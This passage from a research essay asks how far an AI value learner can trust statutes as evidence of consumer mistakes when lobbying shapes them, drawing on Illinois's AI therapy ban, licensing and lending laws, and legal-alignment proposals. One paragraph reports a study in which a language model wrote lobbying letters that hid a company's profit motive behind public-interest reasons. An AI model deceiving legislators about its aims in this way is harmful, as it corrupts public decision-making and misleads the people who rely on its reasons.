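The exemptions for clergy and peer supporters are also hard to explain by risk alone, since an untrained pastor or a recovering addict can give a suicidal person bad advice. But a simple theory of competition does not explain them either. Georgia's lactation law exempted volunteers and left the paid work to licence holders, whereas Illinois lets clergy and peer supporters be paid for helping people whom therapists might otherwise treat. The Act's purpose clause says it aims to respect "individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based mental health support". Regulating what a priest says to a parishioner would also invite a constitutional challenge, and people who seek out a priest generally know that he is not a psychologist.

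In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the researcher levon003 argued that chatbots offering spiritual support remain legal and that AI can still write advice for online peer communities. This seems to read the exemptions too broadly. The Act defines religious counselling as counselling by clergy or other religious leaders, and peer support as help from "individuals with lived experience". A chatbot does not fit either definition. An astrology app might still be legal because it does not claim to improve mental health, but the religious exemption would not be the reason. The exemptions seem designed to protect people who already offered these kinds of help.

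The treatment of physicians has even less to do with risk. A House amendment removed them from the definition of a licensed professional, so, as Gilly points out, the Act's restrictions on using AI apply to a psychiatric nurse but not to a psychiatrist. A program that misreads a patient's mood is no safer because a doctor chose it. Read literally, the amendment would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, since only a "licensed professional" may conduct it, though legislators presumably meant to exempt doctors from the Act altogether. The bill's official history does not record the reason for the change or who requested it. In California, where the record lists supporters and opponents, the state medical association opposed a similar bill.

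The Act also restricts therapists, who cannot give clients a chatbot to use between sessions even if they think it would help. This might suggest that the social workers were not simply seeking an advantage. But limits on AI can also protect therapists' jobs, because a clinic that cannot use AI to treat patients must hire people instead. A health workers' union was among the sponsors of the California bill, which suggests that some workers saw the issue this way. The social workers may have wanted to protect both clients and their own jobs, and the text of the Act does not show which mattered more.

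### The profession's answer

The social workers' association argues that the law protects clients from products that, according to its legislative director, Kyle Hillman, "operate outside every ethical standard we've built to keep clients safe". Therapists must keep confidences and report certain dangers, and they can lose their licences. Morgan added that chatbots have no malpractice liability. After the signing, Hillman said in the Illinois Senate Democratic Caucus' *Villivalam law to safeguard residents from use of AI in mental health* (2025) that the law would protect vulnerable clients, especially children.

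This argument is stronger for therapy than for most licensed work. Clients reveal secrets, often cannot assess the advice they receive, and may have an illness that impairs their judgement. Robinson defends licensing as a way to support relationships of trust, which fits therapists well. But a legislature can also make a company accountable, for example by imposing liability for injuries or requiring confidentiality. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots allows injured users to sue.

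The ban also does not increase the number of therapists. Experts at a 2024 legislative hearing warned against treating AI as "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care", according to the IDFPR release. The warning is sound if patients would otherwise see an expert, but less helpful to someone who cannot afford one. Wright, whose association represents psychologists, thinks rigorously tested chatbots with human monitoring and federal regulation could help meet the need, so mental health professionals are not united behind a permanent ban.

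### Narrower rules

Other states regulate the same products less restrictively. *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker, compares their statutes.

| State | Main rule for AI therapy products | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Up to $10,000 |
| Nevada | No AI presented as a therapist or doctor, or programmed to provide professional mental health care | Up to $15,000 |
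| Tennessee | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Chatbots allowed if users are told they are AI; no selling of users' health information | Up to $2,500 |

Tennessee's rule would address chatbots that invent licence numbers, while still letting people use a chatbot they know to be one. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever a user asks. It also gives companies that file a safety policy a defence against some claims. Ceriotti and Fowler, in *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, describe New York's requirement that AI companions tell users they are not human and have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. Moen counts twelve laws on companion chatbots in eleven states, and these apply to many of the products that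 the Illinois ban probably misses.

Disclosure is not enough for everyone. A user may know that she is talking to software and still be unable to tell whether its advice is sound, and a person in a psychotic episode may not be able to act on a warning. Supporters of a ban are right about this, but safety testing would address the problem more directly. A state has to judge a human therapist largely by her training, whereas testers can put a chatbot through thousands of difficult conversations before it goes on sale. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the model, and short tests might miss problems that develop over months of use.

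The ban on detecting emotions can make people less safe. Teladoc Health, a telemedicine company that opposed the California bill, pointed out that a chatbot must detect a user's mental state to recognise suicidal thoughts and refer her to help. Teladoc has a commercial interest in selling such tools, but the objection is correct. On its face, the Illinois Act would stop a therapist from using software to flag a message from a client in crisis.

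### Similar laws and California's veto

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as having bans by November 2026. The list overstates how similar the laws are, since Tennessee's is a single sentence about advertising. A value learner that counted seven bans would repeat the mistake of treating every state's lactation licence as a ban like Georgia's.

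The laws are not independent judgements either. Moen found that Rhode Island had copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word. Family Service of Rhode Island, which provides behavioural health care, supported the bill in written testimony (Progressive Charlestown, 2026). The Senate sponsor, Lori Urso, objected that AI systems often operate in ways "inconsistent with professional standards" (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots*, 2026). That is a reason to worry about quality, but the professions wrote those standards for people.

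Some measures cover more than therapy. A 2025 California law, AB 489, bars AI systems from posing as licensed health care professionals, including doctors. A New York bill introduced the same year, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice, legal as well as medical, that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The California law addresses deception, but the New York bill could penalise accurate advice even when the user knew she was talking to a chatbot.

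California's therapy bill, SB 903, has the fullest record of who wanted such a law. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the sponsors as the state's associations of psychologists, of marriage and family therapists, and of behavioural health providers. The California Senate Rules Committee adds the health workers' union and lists a state licensing board, the Board of Psychology, as a co-sponsor. Parents' and privacy groups also supported the bill. Opponents in May 2026 included Teladoc, technology and business groups, hospitals and the medical association. They argued that clinicians should be free to choose their tools.

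California's SB 903 began as a close copy of the Illinois Act but became less strict as it moved through the legislature. According to CalMatters, the final version banned offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots but let AI take part in therapeutic decisions and detect emotions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. Organised opposition may have contributed to these changes, though it won few votes. The Senate passed the final version 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), and the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

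While the bill was pending, the Medical Board of California asked for any reports or studies on how the Illinois law had affected residents, but noted that it might be too soon to tell. A useful study would have to show whether people who lost access to AI therapy went to a therapist, switched to a general chatbot or went without help.

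## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Illinois social workers asked for a law against a cheap new competitor, much as American dairy farmers had 139 years earlier. The table compares the laws in all six case studies. It has eight rows because two of the studies each cover two laws with different sponsors. Evidence is "independent" if it came from people who did not stand to gain from the law, or if such people could check it.

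| Law | Who asked | Problem claimed | Independent evidence of the problem | Who gained | Narrower remedy available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational licences | Mostly practitioners' associations | Customers cannot judge quality or safety in advance | Good for midwives, poor for barbers, thin for most others | Existing practitioners, and probably customers in the riskiest work | Often: certification or inspection |
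| Georgia lactation licence, 2016 | Board-certified consultants | Untrained advisers could harm mothers and babies | None that the state council or the court could find | Nobody, because the state never enforced it | Yes: a protected title |
| Margarine tax, 1886 | Dairy producers | Grocers sold margarine as butter | Good, though the extent of the fraud is uncertain | Probably dairy producers | Partly: labels, which bulk sales made less reliable |
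| Pure Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Women's groups, doctors, officials and some producers | Hidden ingredients in food and medicine | Strong: chemical tests | Food buyers and honest producers; medicine buyers less so | The Act mostly used one: honest labels |
| Usury ceilings, 1787–1891 | Unclear | Lenders exploited needy borrowers | Little | Probably established landowners and manufacturers | Probably: clear statements of the price |
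| Uniform Small Loan Law, 1914–43 | A charitable foundation and licensed lenders | Illegal lenders hid very high charges | Strong on hidden charges, weak on whether borrowers regretted their loans | Licensed lenders, and probably some borrowers | Charitable lending, which had failed to change the market |
| Bankruptcy Act, 2005 | Banks, card issuers and car lenders | People who could repay were escaping their debts | Weak: perhaps 3 to 10 per cent of filers could repay much | Lenders, and risky borrowers who never needed bankruptcy | Yes: a means test without new costs for every filer |
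| Illinois AI therapy law, 2025 | Social workers | Chatbots gave dangerous advice and posed as therapists | Good that both happened, none on how often patients were hurt | Probably therapists; the effect on patients is unknown | Yes: bans on impersonation, and safety testing |

### What the laws share

Organised groups that stood to gain helped obtain seven of the eight statutes. For the usury ceilings, the evidence shows who stood to gain but not who asked for them.

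All eight laws addressed a harm that was real or at least plausible, but that standard is easy to meet. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) points out that in every job some customer eventually suffers an injury or a financial loss. A profession that wants a licence can therefore usually find an example. Showing how often the harm occurs is much harder. Nobody knows how much of the butter on sale in 1885 was really margarine, or how many people therapy chatbots have hurt.

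Most of the remedies went beyond the harm or failed to address part of it. Congress taxed margarine even when it was accurately labeled. Illinois banned tested therapy programs but probably did not restrict untested companion chatbots. The 2005 Act raised the cost of bankruptcy for uninsured hospital patients as well as for people who could have repaid.

The 1906 Act matched its remedy to the harm most closely, perhaps because so many organised groups had spent years blocking one another's bills. Opposition seems to have narrowed other laws too. Pennsylvanians petitioned Congress in 1886 for a margarine tax of ten cents a pound, but Congress set it at two cents. Congress softened the bankruptcy means test over seven versions, and California's AI therapy bill became less strict while technology companies and hospitals were opposing it. Becker's model of competing pressure groups would predict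 something like this. But eight laws are a small sample, and they are well documented partly because interest groups fought over them, so they can't show how common the pattern is in consumer law.

### Where they differ

Most of these laws added a restriction, but the 2005 Act weakened a protection. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use "corrosive capture" to mean an industry getting rules weakened at the public's expense, and they think much of the recent debate about capture is about this kind. They consider corrosive capture more likely when a regulator weakens a rule than when elected legislators vote to change one, so the 2005 Act is a borderline example.

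The distinction affects what evidence a value learner has left after it discounts a law. If it ignored Georgia's licence, it could still use what mothers chose for themselves. Without the 2005 Act, it would fall back on the earlier bankruptcy code, which a legislature also wrote and which the learner would have to examine in the same way. A law that relaxes a rule can still help consumers. The Uniform Small Loan Law relaxed one with lenders' support, and it gave borrowers a legal alternative to lenders who charged 400 per cent.

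Professions and lenders also want different things from a law. A profession usually wants fewer people in its trade, and its members often administer the rule afterwards. The 2013 version of Georgia's bill would have created a licensing board of four lactation consultants and one member of the public, according to the Georgia Occupational Regulation Review Council. The lenders wanted better terms for making or collecting loans, and they did not decide individual cases once the law had passed. They were also less united. Car lenders gained at card issuers' expense in 2005, and Hodson broke his agreement with the small lenders' own association. A value learner studying a licensing law therefore needs to look at how the board has applied the statute as well as at its text.

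The role of experts varied even more, including whether they made their allies give anything up. The Russell Sage Foundation led the small lenders and made them accept a ban on fees. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry defined whiskey the way its allies, the straight-whiskey distillers, wanted, so the definition required no concession from them. In 2005 almost all the bankruptcy professors at major law schools opposed the lenders' bill, and Congress passed it anyway.

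### Signs of lobbying and where they mislead

Some features of a statute suggest that a group with something to gain shaped it. One is a grandfather clause, which exempts people already practising from the new requirements. Such an exemption is odd if untrained practitioners are dangerous. But Carollo and colleagues found these clauses in most licensing statutes, so we can't use them to tell which licences are justified.

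The absence of grandfathering also does not necessarily show that a legislature took safety seriously. The Georgia Attorney General advised that existing counsellors could not continue working under the lactation law, but the board-certified consultants who had campaigned for it needed no exemption, because it made their certificate the qualification.

Exemptions for a sponsor's allies raise similar doubts. Georgia's Supreme Court takes unequal treatment as evidence that a restriction is unnecessary. Boggs cited a 1961 decision against a licence for plumbers and steam fitters that exempted employees of public utilities. The court had seen no reasonable basis for that distinction. But an exemption can also protect a sponsor's competitors, as the Illinois exemption for clergy and peer supporters does.

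Passing over a milder rule raises the suspicion that a legislature wanted to keep competitors out. In a 1931 case that Boggs also cites, Georgia's court noted that a city could prevent bad plumbing by inspecting the work, without limiting who may do it. Inspection suits plumbing because the pipes can be checked after the work is done, but an inspector who arrives after a birth is too late to help the mother. States could have chosen a milder rule for midwives too, certifying them while leaving mothers free to hire anyone, but the licensing laws they chose saved lives.

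A lack of consumer demand for the law is the least reliable sign. The Institute for Justice found that industry insiders were behind 82 per cent of the Georgia bills in its review data, so this test would count against most of them. Small borrowers did not organise to demand the Uniform Small Loan Law, although lenders had cheated many of them with hidden charges. Consumer demand can also mislead. Colorado's dialysis patients supported regulating technicians, but reviewers found no evidence that regulation would make treatment safer.

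Georgia's lactation law had all of these four signs except grandfathering, but the best reason to distrust it is that nobody could find an injury.

### How much a law's origins prove

Carpenter and Moss would call a rule captured only if three conditions hold. A critic alleging capture must offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute. The rule must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must also have pursued the shift deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or made a profit is not enough. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

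Large firms had complied with limits on cotton dust in American workplaces and no longer pressed for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred in 1992 that these firms valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive through inertia, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public supports it.

The margarine tax is probably the clearest case of capture among the eight by these tests, if dairy producers can stand in for the regulated industry, as Carpenter and Moss allow. The producers campaigned for the tax, and it penalised people who knew what they were buying. Georgia's licence comes close, but the state never enforced the law, so the harm to mothers was only predicted. The usury ceilings fail the tests for lack of evidence that landowners asked for them. In Illinois the social workers called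 the bill their own initiative, but nobody yet knows whether it left the public worse off.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the state abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, lobbying reduces the rule's benefits, but the public still gains on balance. A law passed purely to please an industry may therefore be only weakly captured. For example, requiring too much training for a surgeon's licence may still leave patients better off than requiring no licence at all.

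Wallach, a reviewer quoted in Democracy Journal, called Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture "an exceptionally demanding definition". The closest American example they can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the airline industry, and even there they think proof of the industry's role is hard to find. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they believe mistaken diagnoses are far more common.

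That trade-off makes sense for someone deciding whether to abolish a rule. A value learner only has to decide how far to trust a label, so it can lower its confidence somewhat on evidence well short of proof. It will also need a different measure of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one could judge the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. This works for an agency suspected of ignoring its statute, but it is circular when the statute itself is in doubt.

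### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbying may also be less like bribery than it is in the simplest models. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from the puzzle that lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, which would waste effort if the aim were to change votes. The sums are also strangely small. In one study they discuss, farm groups were estimated to have bought votes during debate on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators are short of time, and lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour to those who share their goals.

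Suppose a legislator's office has 40 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on therapy chatbots. If a lobbyist hands over research that would have taken the staff 10 hours, the office has 50 hours of work to allocate. If it keeps the same proportions as before, 12.5 hours will go to chatbots, so the staff will do only 2.5 hours themselves and spend the time saved on other subjects. The lobbyist does better by matching the office's effort. If each staff hour on chatbots brings an hour of the lobbyist's help, 10 staff hours produce 20 hours of work, which makes chatbots a more rewarding use of staff time. The legislator may then neglect other subjects, although nobody's opinion has changed.

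This fits the Georgia case, where Representative Cooper brought the lactation bill back against the review council's advice, as a committed ally would. Hall and Deardorff also warn that studies of votes will underestimate the effect of lobbying that works by helping allies. That may be why Nunez and Rosenthal found that contributions changed so few bankruptcy votes.

Hall and Deardorff built their theory to explain facts political scientists already knew, and they left most of its predictions for others to test. They accept that lobbyists also try to change minds, mainly when a public vote looks close and a legislator has no strong view. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a later review by Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), covers both exchanges of favours and the supply of information.

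If the theory is right, legislators who deny selling their votes are usually telling the truth. But groups with money still get more of a legislature's time, and Hall and Deardorff conclude that this can distort representation even when every representative behaves honestly. Many statutes would then address real consumer mistakes, but mostly those that some group could afford to lobby about.

A sponsor's self-interest also does not show that a law is bad, as Kahn argued, or that the sponsor's claims are false. Wansley gives the example of insurers, who pay out less when their customers are safer and so have a selfish reason to support safety rules. The American Medical Association competed with patent medicines and was right that they were dangerous. Small lenders wanted a higher legal interest rate and were right that a very low one would drive them out of business, as later happened in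 New Jersey.

In both of those cases, outsiders could check the claims by testing a tonic for opium or counting the lenders that closed. Self-interest is a bigger problem when the evidence comes only from people who would benefit from the law, as with the stories about chatbots that therapists told the sponsor of the Illinois bill.

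## What an enacted statute tells a value learner

Several researchers have proposed that AI systems should take their values, or at least their limits, from law. People disagree about ethics, and a legislature has a mandate from the people an AI system will affect, while a company that writes its own principles for the system does not. But the proposals use law in different ways, and lobbying weakens some of them much more than others.

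### Law as a record of values

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, wants AI systems to treat public law as a constantly updated store of democratically endorsed values, from which they could learn mainly what not to do. On this view, even an ordinary statute is informative. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, may show that legislators think doing so seriously risks a crash. Nay argues that polls and ethical theories are worse sources of values. Poll results depend on how questions are worded, and polls cover only mainstream issues. There is no agreed way to test or revise ethical theories, whereas courts settle disputes about law and legislatures amend it.

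Nay concedes that law partly reflects political power and that interest groups can influence legislation. But Nay argues that legislation still largely reflects what citizens believe, because legislators who defy or misjudge public opinion risk losing their jobs. Nay takes this argument from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who suggests thinking of a statute as a summary of the polls that legislators relied on, weighted by their expert judgment of which polls to trust. Nay says that how much weight each law deserves is an open research question.

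*A Case for AI Safety via Law* (Johnston, 2023) goes further and calls democratic law and consensus ethics essentially equivalent. Johnston objects to AI systems that learn values by watching people, because people behave inconsistently and irrationally, and wants AI systems to "do as we legislate, not as we do". Being able to learn values from legislation in this way would be useful for a value learner.

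On lobbying, Johnston asserts that a minority, however powerful, "cannot game laws to achieve selfish ends", and supports this by describing law as the product of rational negotiation and the accumulated wisdom of crowds. But earlier in the essay, Johnston lists corruption and susceptibility to gaming among the justified criticisms of legal systems. The margarine tax is also hard to reconcile with the claim that minorities cannot game laws. The claim makes more sense as a standard that good law should meet, and Johnston does say that democratic law, to be effective, should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of the people it affects. A value learner would then need some way to tell which statutes meet that standard.

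### Obeying a law and learning from it

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a more modest case in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which surveys research on building AI systems that comply with legal rules, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, or copy legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They regard legal compliance as necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour, since law encodes only a small part of what a community values. Their main reason for using law is its legitimacy, because it ideally comes from transparent institutions that answer to the public.

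Kolt and colleagues also recognise that laws can reflect inequalities of power. They ask, for instance, whether an AI system should uphold a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. They leave the question open, partly because a system that chose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. They also mention regulatory capture, but as a parallel to a future problem in which AI systems help write the rules that govern them.

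This position holds up fairly well even when lobbying has shaped a statute, because obeying a law does not require believing anything about consumers. If Georgia had enforced its lactation licence, an AI assistant could have declined to book a paid session with an unlicensed counsellor and still have concluded that the mother was right to want one. A value learner can likewise discount a statute as evidence of consumer error without breaking it. The worry that AI systems will pick and choose among laws is about obedience, so it has little force against discounting.

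However, obeying a law can require a judgement about its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of proposals for law-following AI, argues that a system that follows the spirit of the law has to infer the purpose behind each rule, which brings back the problem of learning values. For example, a new yellow spread invented in 1890 and honestly labelled might have fallen outside the wording of the margarine tax. Taxing it would have fitted the spirit of the law if the purpose was to protect dairy farmers, but not if the purpose was to prevent fraud.

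### Borrowing the judge's method

Judges face this difficulty all the time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) proposes that AI researchers learn from how judges handle it. The essay is more about methods of reasoning than the content of statutes. One method comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. His ideal judge first discards any interpretation that does not fit the existing law or fails to state a principle of justice, then picks the remaining one that shows the community's law in its best light.

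Reading a statute in its best light may help a judge decide a case, but it would be a bad way to find out why the law exists. "Congress wished to enrich dairy farmers" is not a principle of justice, so Dworkin's judge would reject it at the first stage, even if it explained the tax on honestly labelled margarine better than any other theory. A value learner that read every statute this way would attribute a public purpose even to laws that lobbies obtained for their own benefit.

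Caputo's other main source is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that judges reason by analogy from one concrete case to another. Sunstein thinks this lets people with different values live under the same law, because they can reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it. Caputo wants to use these agreements to align AI systems with a divided public, by having people with different principles judge the same concrete cases. But Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists also have an agreement of this kind. Both want the bars shut on Sunday, and the statute the legislature passes doesn't record whose reasons prevailed. Because such agreements leave the reasons open, they are useful for governing but poor evidence about consumers.

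### Whether laws follow public opinion

Nay's reply about citizens' beliefs is an empirical claim, and political scientists have tested it. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in areas such as abortion, health care and education. Few pollsters survey every state, so Lax and Phillips used national polls to estimate how opinion varied with people's characteristics and where they lived, then adjusted the estimates to each state's population. This technique partly addresses Nay's complaint that polls are unavailable at the local level.

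They found that states with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but that state law matched the majority's view only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. These results are compatible. If every state adopted a policy only when at least 70 per cent of its residents supported it, opinion would predict the law perfectly, yet every state with support between 50 and 70 per cent would lack a policy that most of its residents wanted.

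In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) collected 1,779 questions that pollsters had asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed national policy changes, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then predicted adoption from three factors together: the views of middle-income people, the views of people near the top of the income scale, and the positions of major interest groups. High earners and interest groups each had a substantial estimated effect, while the estimated effect of middle-income people's views was close to zero.

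Critics have disputed the last of these results. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test would tend to understate ordinary citizens' influence. Middle-income and richer people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle class.

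This dispute matters less for a value learner than it does for democracy. The learner needs laws to match what people want, and the match is just as good if legislators were listening to richer people who happened to agree, so the overlap between income groups is reassuring. Interest groups are more worrying, because in Gilens and Page's data their positions had almost no correlation with the views of middle-income people. Knowing that major lobbies wanted a law therefore tells us very little about whether the public wanted it too.

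Newer studies of the states give Nay more support, at least over long periods. Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used data from 1936 to 2014 and found that when a state's public became more liberal, its policies tended to follow gradually, over many years. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, compared each state's minimum wage with the one its residents said they wanted. States whose residents wanted a higher minimum tended to have one, but the legal minimum was about two dollars lower on average than residents wanted. The gap was smaller where citizens could put laws to a popular vote. A value learner could use these statutes to rank states quite well by how high a minimum their residents want, but if it assumed that the legal minimum was the amount residents want, its estimates would be too low in nearly every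 state.

This evidence doesn't cover most consumer protection law. Pollsters ask about issues like abortion and the minimum wage, but seldom about who should be allowed to give breastfeeding advice. Lax and Phillips found that law matched opinion better on issues that got more public attention, as McAdams's argument would predict, since voters can't punish a legislator for a bill they have never heard of. Nay counts polls' restriction to mainstream issues as a point in favour of legislation. But without polls on obscure issues, nobody can check whether legislation reflects public opinion on them, and those are the issues on which a lobby has the least to fear from voters.

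Even if a law matches majority opinion perfectly, the choice it restricts may not be a mistake, because a majority can disapprove of a choice that the people who make it never regret.

### How much a licence reveals

A small example gives a sense of how much lobbying weakens the evidence. Suppose a proposed licence would raise incumbents' income by 10 and cost would-be entrants 8. Consumers would pay 5 more in higher prices, but the licence would save them m by preventing mistakes, such as hiring someone incompetent. The net effect on everyone together is

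10 − 8 − 5 + m = m − 3,

so the licence improves welfare only if m is more than 3.

Now suppose only the incumbents are organised. In the model of lobbying described earlier, the lawmaker gives their gains a weight of 1 + ψ and everyone else's gains and losses a weight of ψ. The lawmaker's payoff from the licence is therefore

10(1 + ψ) − 8ψ − 5ψ + ψm = 10 + ψ(m − 3),

and the licence passes whenever m is more than 3 − 10/ψ.

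If ψ is 1, this bound is −7, so the lawmaker would pass the licence even if it prevented no mistakes and caused new ones worth 7, perhaps by making the service so expensive that people attempted dangerous repairs themselves. A value learner could then infer almost nothing about mistakes from the enactment. If ψ is 10, the bound is 2, and the learner can rule out cases in which the licence would prevent few mistakes or none.

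Suppose that before the vote a value learner considers every value of m between 0 and 10 equally likely, so it starts with a 70 per cent probability that the licence improves welfare.

| Weight on welfare, ψ | Licence passes if m is more than | Chance that the licence improves welfare, once enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 70% |
| 2 | −2 | 70% |
| 5 | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 49 | 2.8 | 97% |

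For any ψ up to 3⅓, a value learner learns nothing about m from the vote, because the lawmaker would have passed the licence whatever m was. The last row uses the value of ψ implied by Goldberg and Maggi's estimate for American trade barriers. That value is probably too high for an obscure licensing bill.

Even the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons. Consumers benefit overall only if m is more than 5, because they pay the higher prices. A lawmaker who ignored lobbyists would still pass licences with m between 3 and 5, so on these assumptions consumers would lose from about 29 per cent of the licences that lawmaker enacted. The lawmaker also acts on a belief about m that may rest largely on information from the incumbents. Finally, m is a total, so a value of 4 could mean that most customers were choosing badly, or that a few suffered serious injuries while everyone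 else chose well.

The size of the incumbents' gain matters as much as ψ. Nobody makes much money from a ban on using a phone while driving, so whatever the value of ψ, the lawmaker has little reason to pass one unless the benefits seem to exceed the inconvenience. Nay's example is therefore a favourable one, because the ban is good evidence that legislators saw a danger. Some of that danger is to other people on the road, though, so the ban is an imperfect label for drivers' own mistakes. A licence that raises the income of the people who asked for it is much harder to interpret.

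### The same problem, one level up

The value learner uses statutes because a borrower's behaviour doesn't show whether they wanted an expensive loan or made a mistake. But using a statute means interpreting the lawmaker's behaviour instead. A lawmaker may pass the licence because they believe consumers are making costly mistakes, or because they care a great deal about incumbents. A lawmaker with ψ = 1 who thinks the licence prevents no mistakes votes the same way as one with ψ = 50 who thinks it prevents mistakes worth 6.

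Collecting more statutes doesn't help by itself. Suppose the learner has a record of every licensing bill a legislature ever considered, and knows exactly what each would have done to incomes and prices. For any value of ψ, the learner can explain the whole record by supposing that lawmakers thought m was above the bound for every bill that passed and below it for every bill that failed. The record therefore fits every value of ψ equally well. This is a simpler form of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with the lawmaker's weights in place of the reward and the lawmaker's beliefs about consumers in place of the planner. As in their version, the learner needs something from outside the record to choose between values of ψ.

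The reasons legislators give for a statute are easy to produce, which makes them weaker evidence of the values behind it. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), a language model drafted letters on behalf of a drug company about a bill to let Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The first letter mostly endorsed the bill. Nay then told the model to propose changes that would raise the company's profits, and to justify them on broader grounds without revealing the real aim. In the next letter, the model asked that negotiators consider the cost of research and marketing, so that prices would be "fair and reasonable". A legislator who adopted the amendment could sincerely repeat that reason without knowing that it was written to hide a profit motive.

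Nay worries that AI lobbying could drift away from what any citizen intends and so corrupt law as a source of values for AI. But Nay also thinks cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and ordinary citizens more than it helps well-funded organisations. Caputo is similarly hopeful. Most people lack the time to follow the local government proceedings that affect them, but an AI agent that knew their preferences could attend for them and narrow the gap between what they want and what becomes law.

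In the licence example, representation of this kind would make statutes better evidence. If consumers and entrants were as well organised as incumbents, everyone would have the same weight, and the licence would pass only when m was more than 3. But if consumers had agents and future entrants did not, because most of them had not yet thought of joining the trade, the bound at ψ = 1 would rise only from −7 to −1. A value learner would still learn almost nothing from enactment.

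### What a missing statute reveals

The same arithmetic suggests that the absence of a statute also gives a value learner only weak evidence, in this case that people are choosing well. Suppose a safety rule would cost an organised industry 10 and save unorganised consumers m, with no other effects. The rule is worth having if m is more than 10, but it passes only if m is more than 10 + 10/ψ, because the lawmaker's payoff from it is ψm − 10(1 + ψ).

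At ψ = 10, the rule passes only if m exceeds 11, so lobbying blocks very few worthwhile rules. At ψ = 1, m must exceed 20. Consumers' mistakes could then cost them 19, nearly twice the cost of preventing them, and no law would pass. Before 1906, newspapers that depended on patent-medicine advertising helped prevent a federal law. A learner that took the absence of a law as approval of the unregulated market would have wrongly concluded that Americans knew what was in their tonics.

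Lobbying is only one reason for a gap. Laws are also difficult to change, even when most people want the change. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals with narrow majority support became policy only about 30 per cent of the time, and those that 80 per cent of the public favoured only about 43 per cent. Many mistakes never lead to a vote because the people who make them have no organisation to draft a bill or find a sponsor. This was true of small borrowers until the Russell Sage Foundation took up their cause.

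Legislators leave some gaps in statutes deliberately. Free-speech protections may rule out certain restrictions on AI systems, as Kolt and colleagues note, no matter how bad a chatbot's advice is. Legislators may also agree that a choice is usually a mistake but still think that adults are entitled to make it. A value learner that treated their restraint as approval would help people do things that nearly everyone, including the legislators, expected them to regret.

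## Ways to discount statutes shaped by lobbying

A value learner needs a discount that varies from law to law, because rejecting every statute with a self-interested sponsor would discard the midwifery laws and the Pure Food and Drugs Act along with the margarine tax. It could compare statutes with independent reviews, estimate how reliable each legislature is, estimate political weights and correct for them, or learn from a law's stated purpose instead of its rules.

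Nobody designed these methods for value learners. Economists have estimated political weights from real trade barriers, and judges routinely interpret statutes according to their purposes. The reliability models come from medicine and data labelling and would have to be extended to statutes. The comparison with reviews can draw on records of real licensing bills, but Sanchez and colleagues collected those records to judge licensing policy, not to measure how much a statute reveals about customers.

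### Comparing statutes with independent reviews

Suppose for the moment that sunrise reviewers are always right about whether customers need an occupation to be licensed. A value learner could then calculate the share of reviewed and enacted licences that the reviewers supported, and apply that share to enacted licences that nobody reviewed.

Reviewers recommended a licence in 20 per cent of cases. Legislatures enacted 73 per cent of the new licences that groups requested and reviewers supported. They also enacted 84 of the 273 that reviewers had not recommended, or 31 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an enacted licence had the reviewers' support is

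(0.20 × 0.73) / (0.20 × 0.73 + 0.80 × 0.31) ≈ 0.37.

Enactment therefore raises the chance from 20 to 37 per cent. This result depends little on the 73 per cent figure, since any rate from 60 to 90 per cent gives a chance between 33 and 42 per cent.

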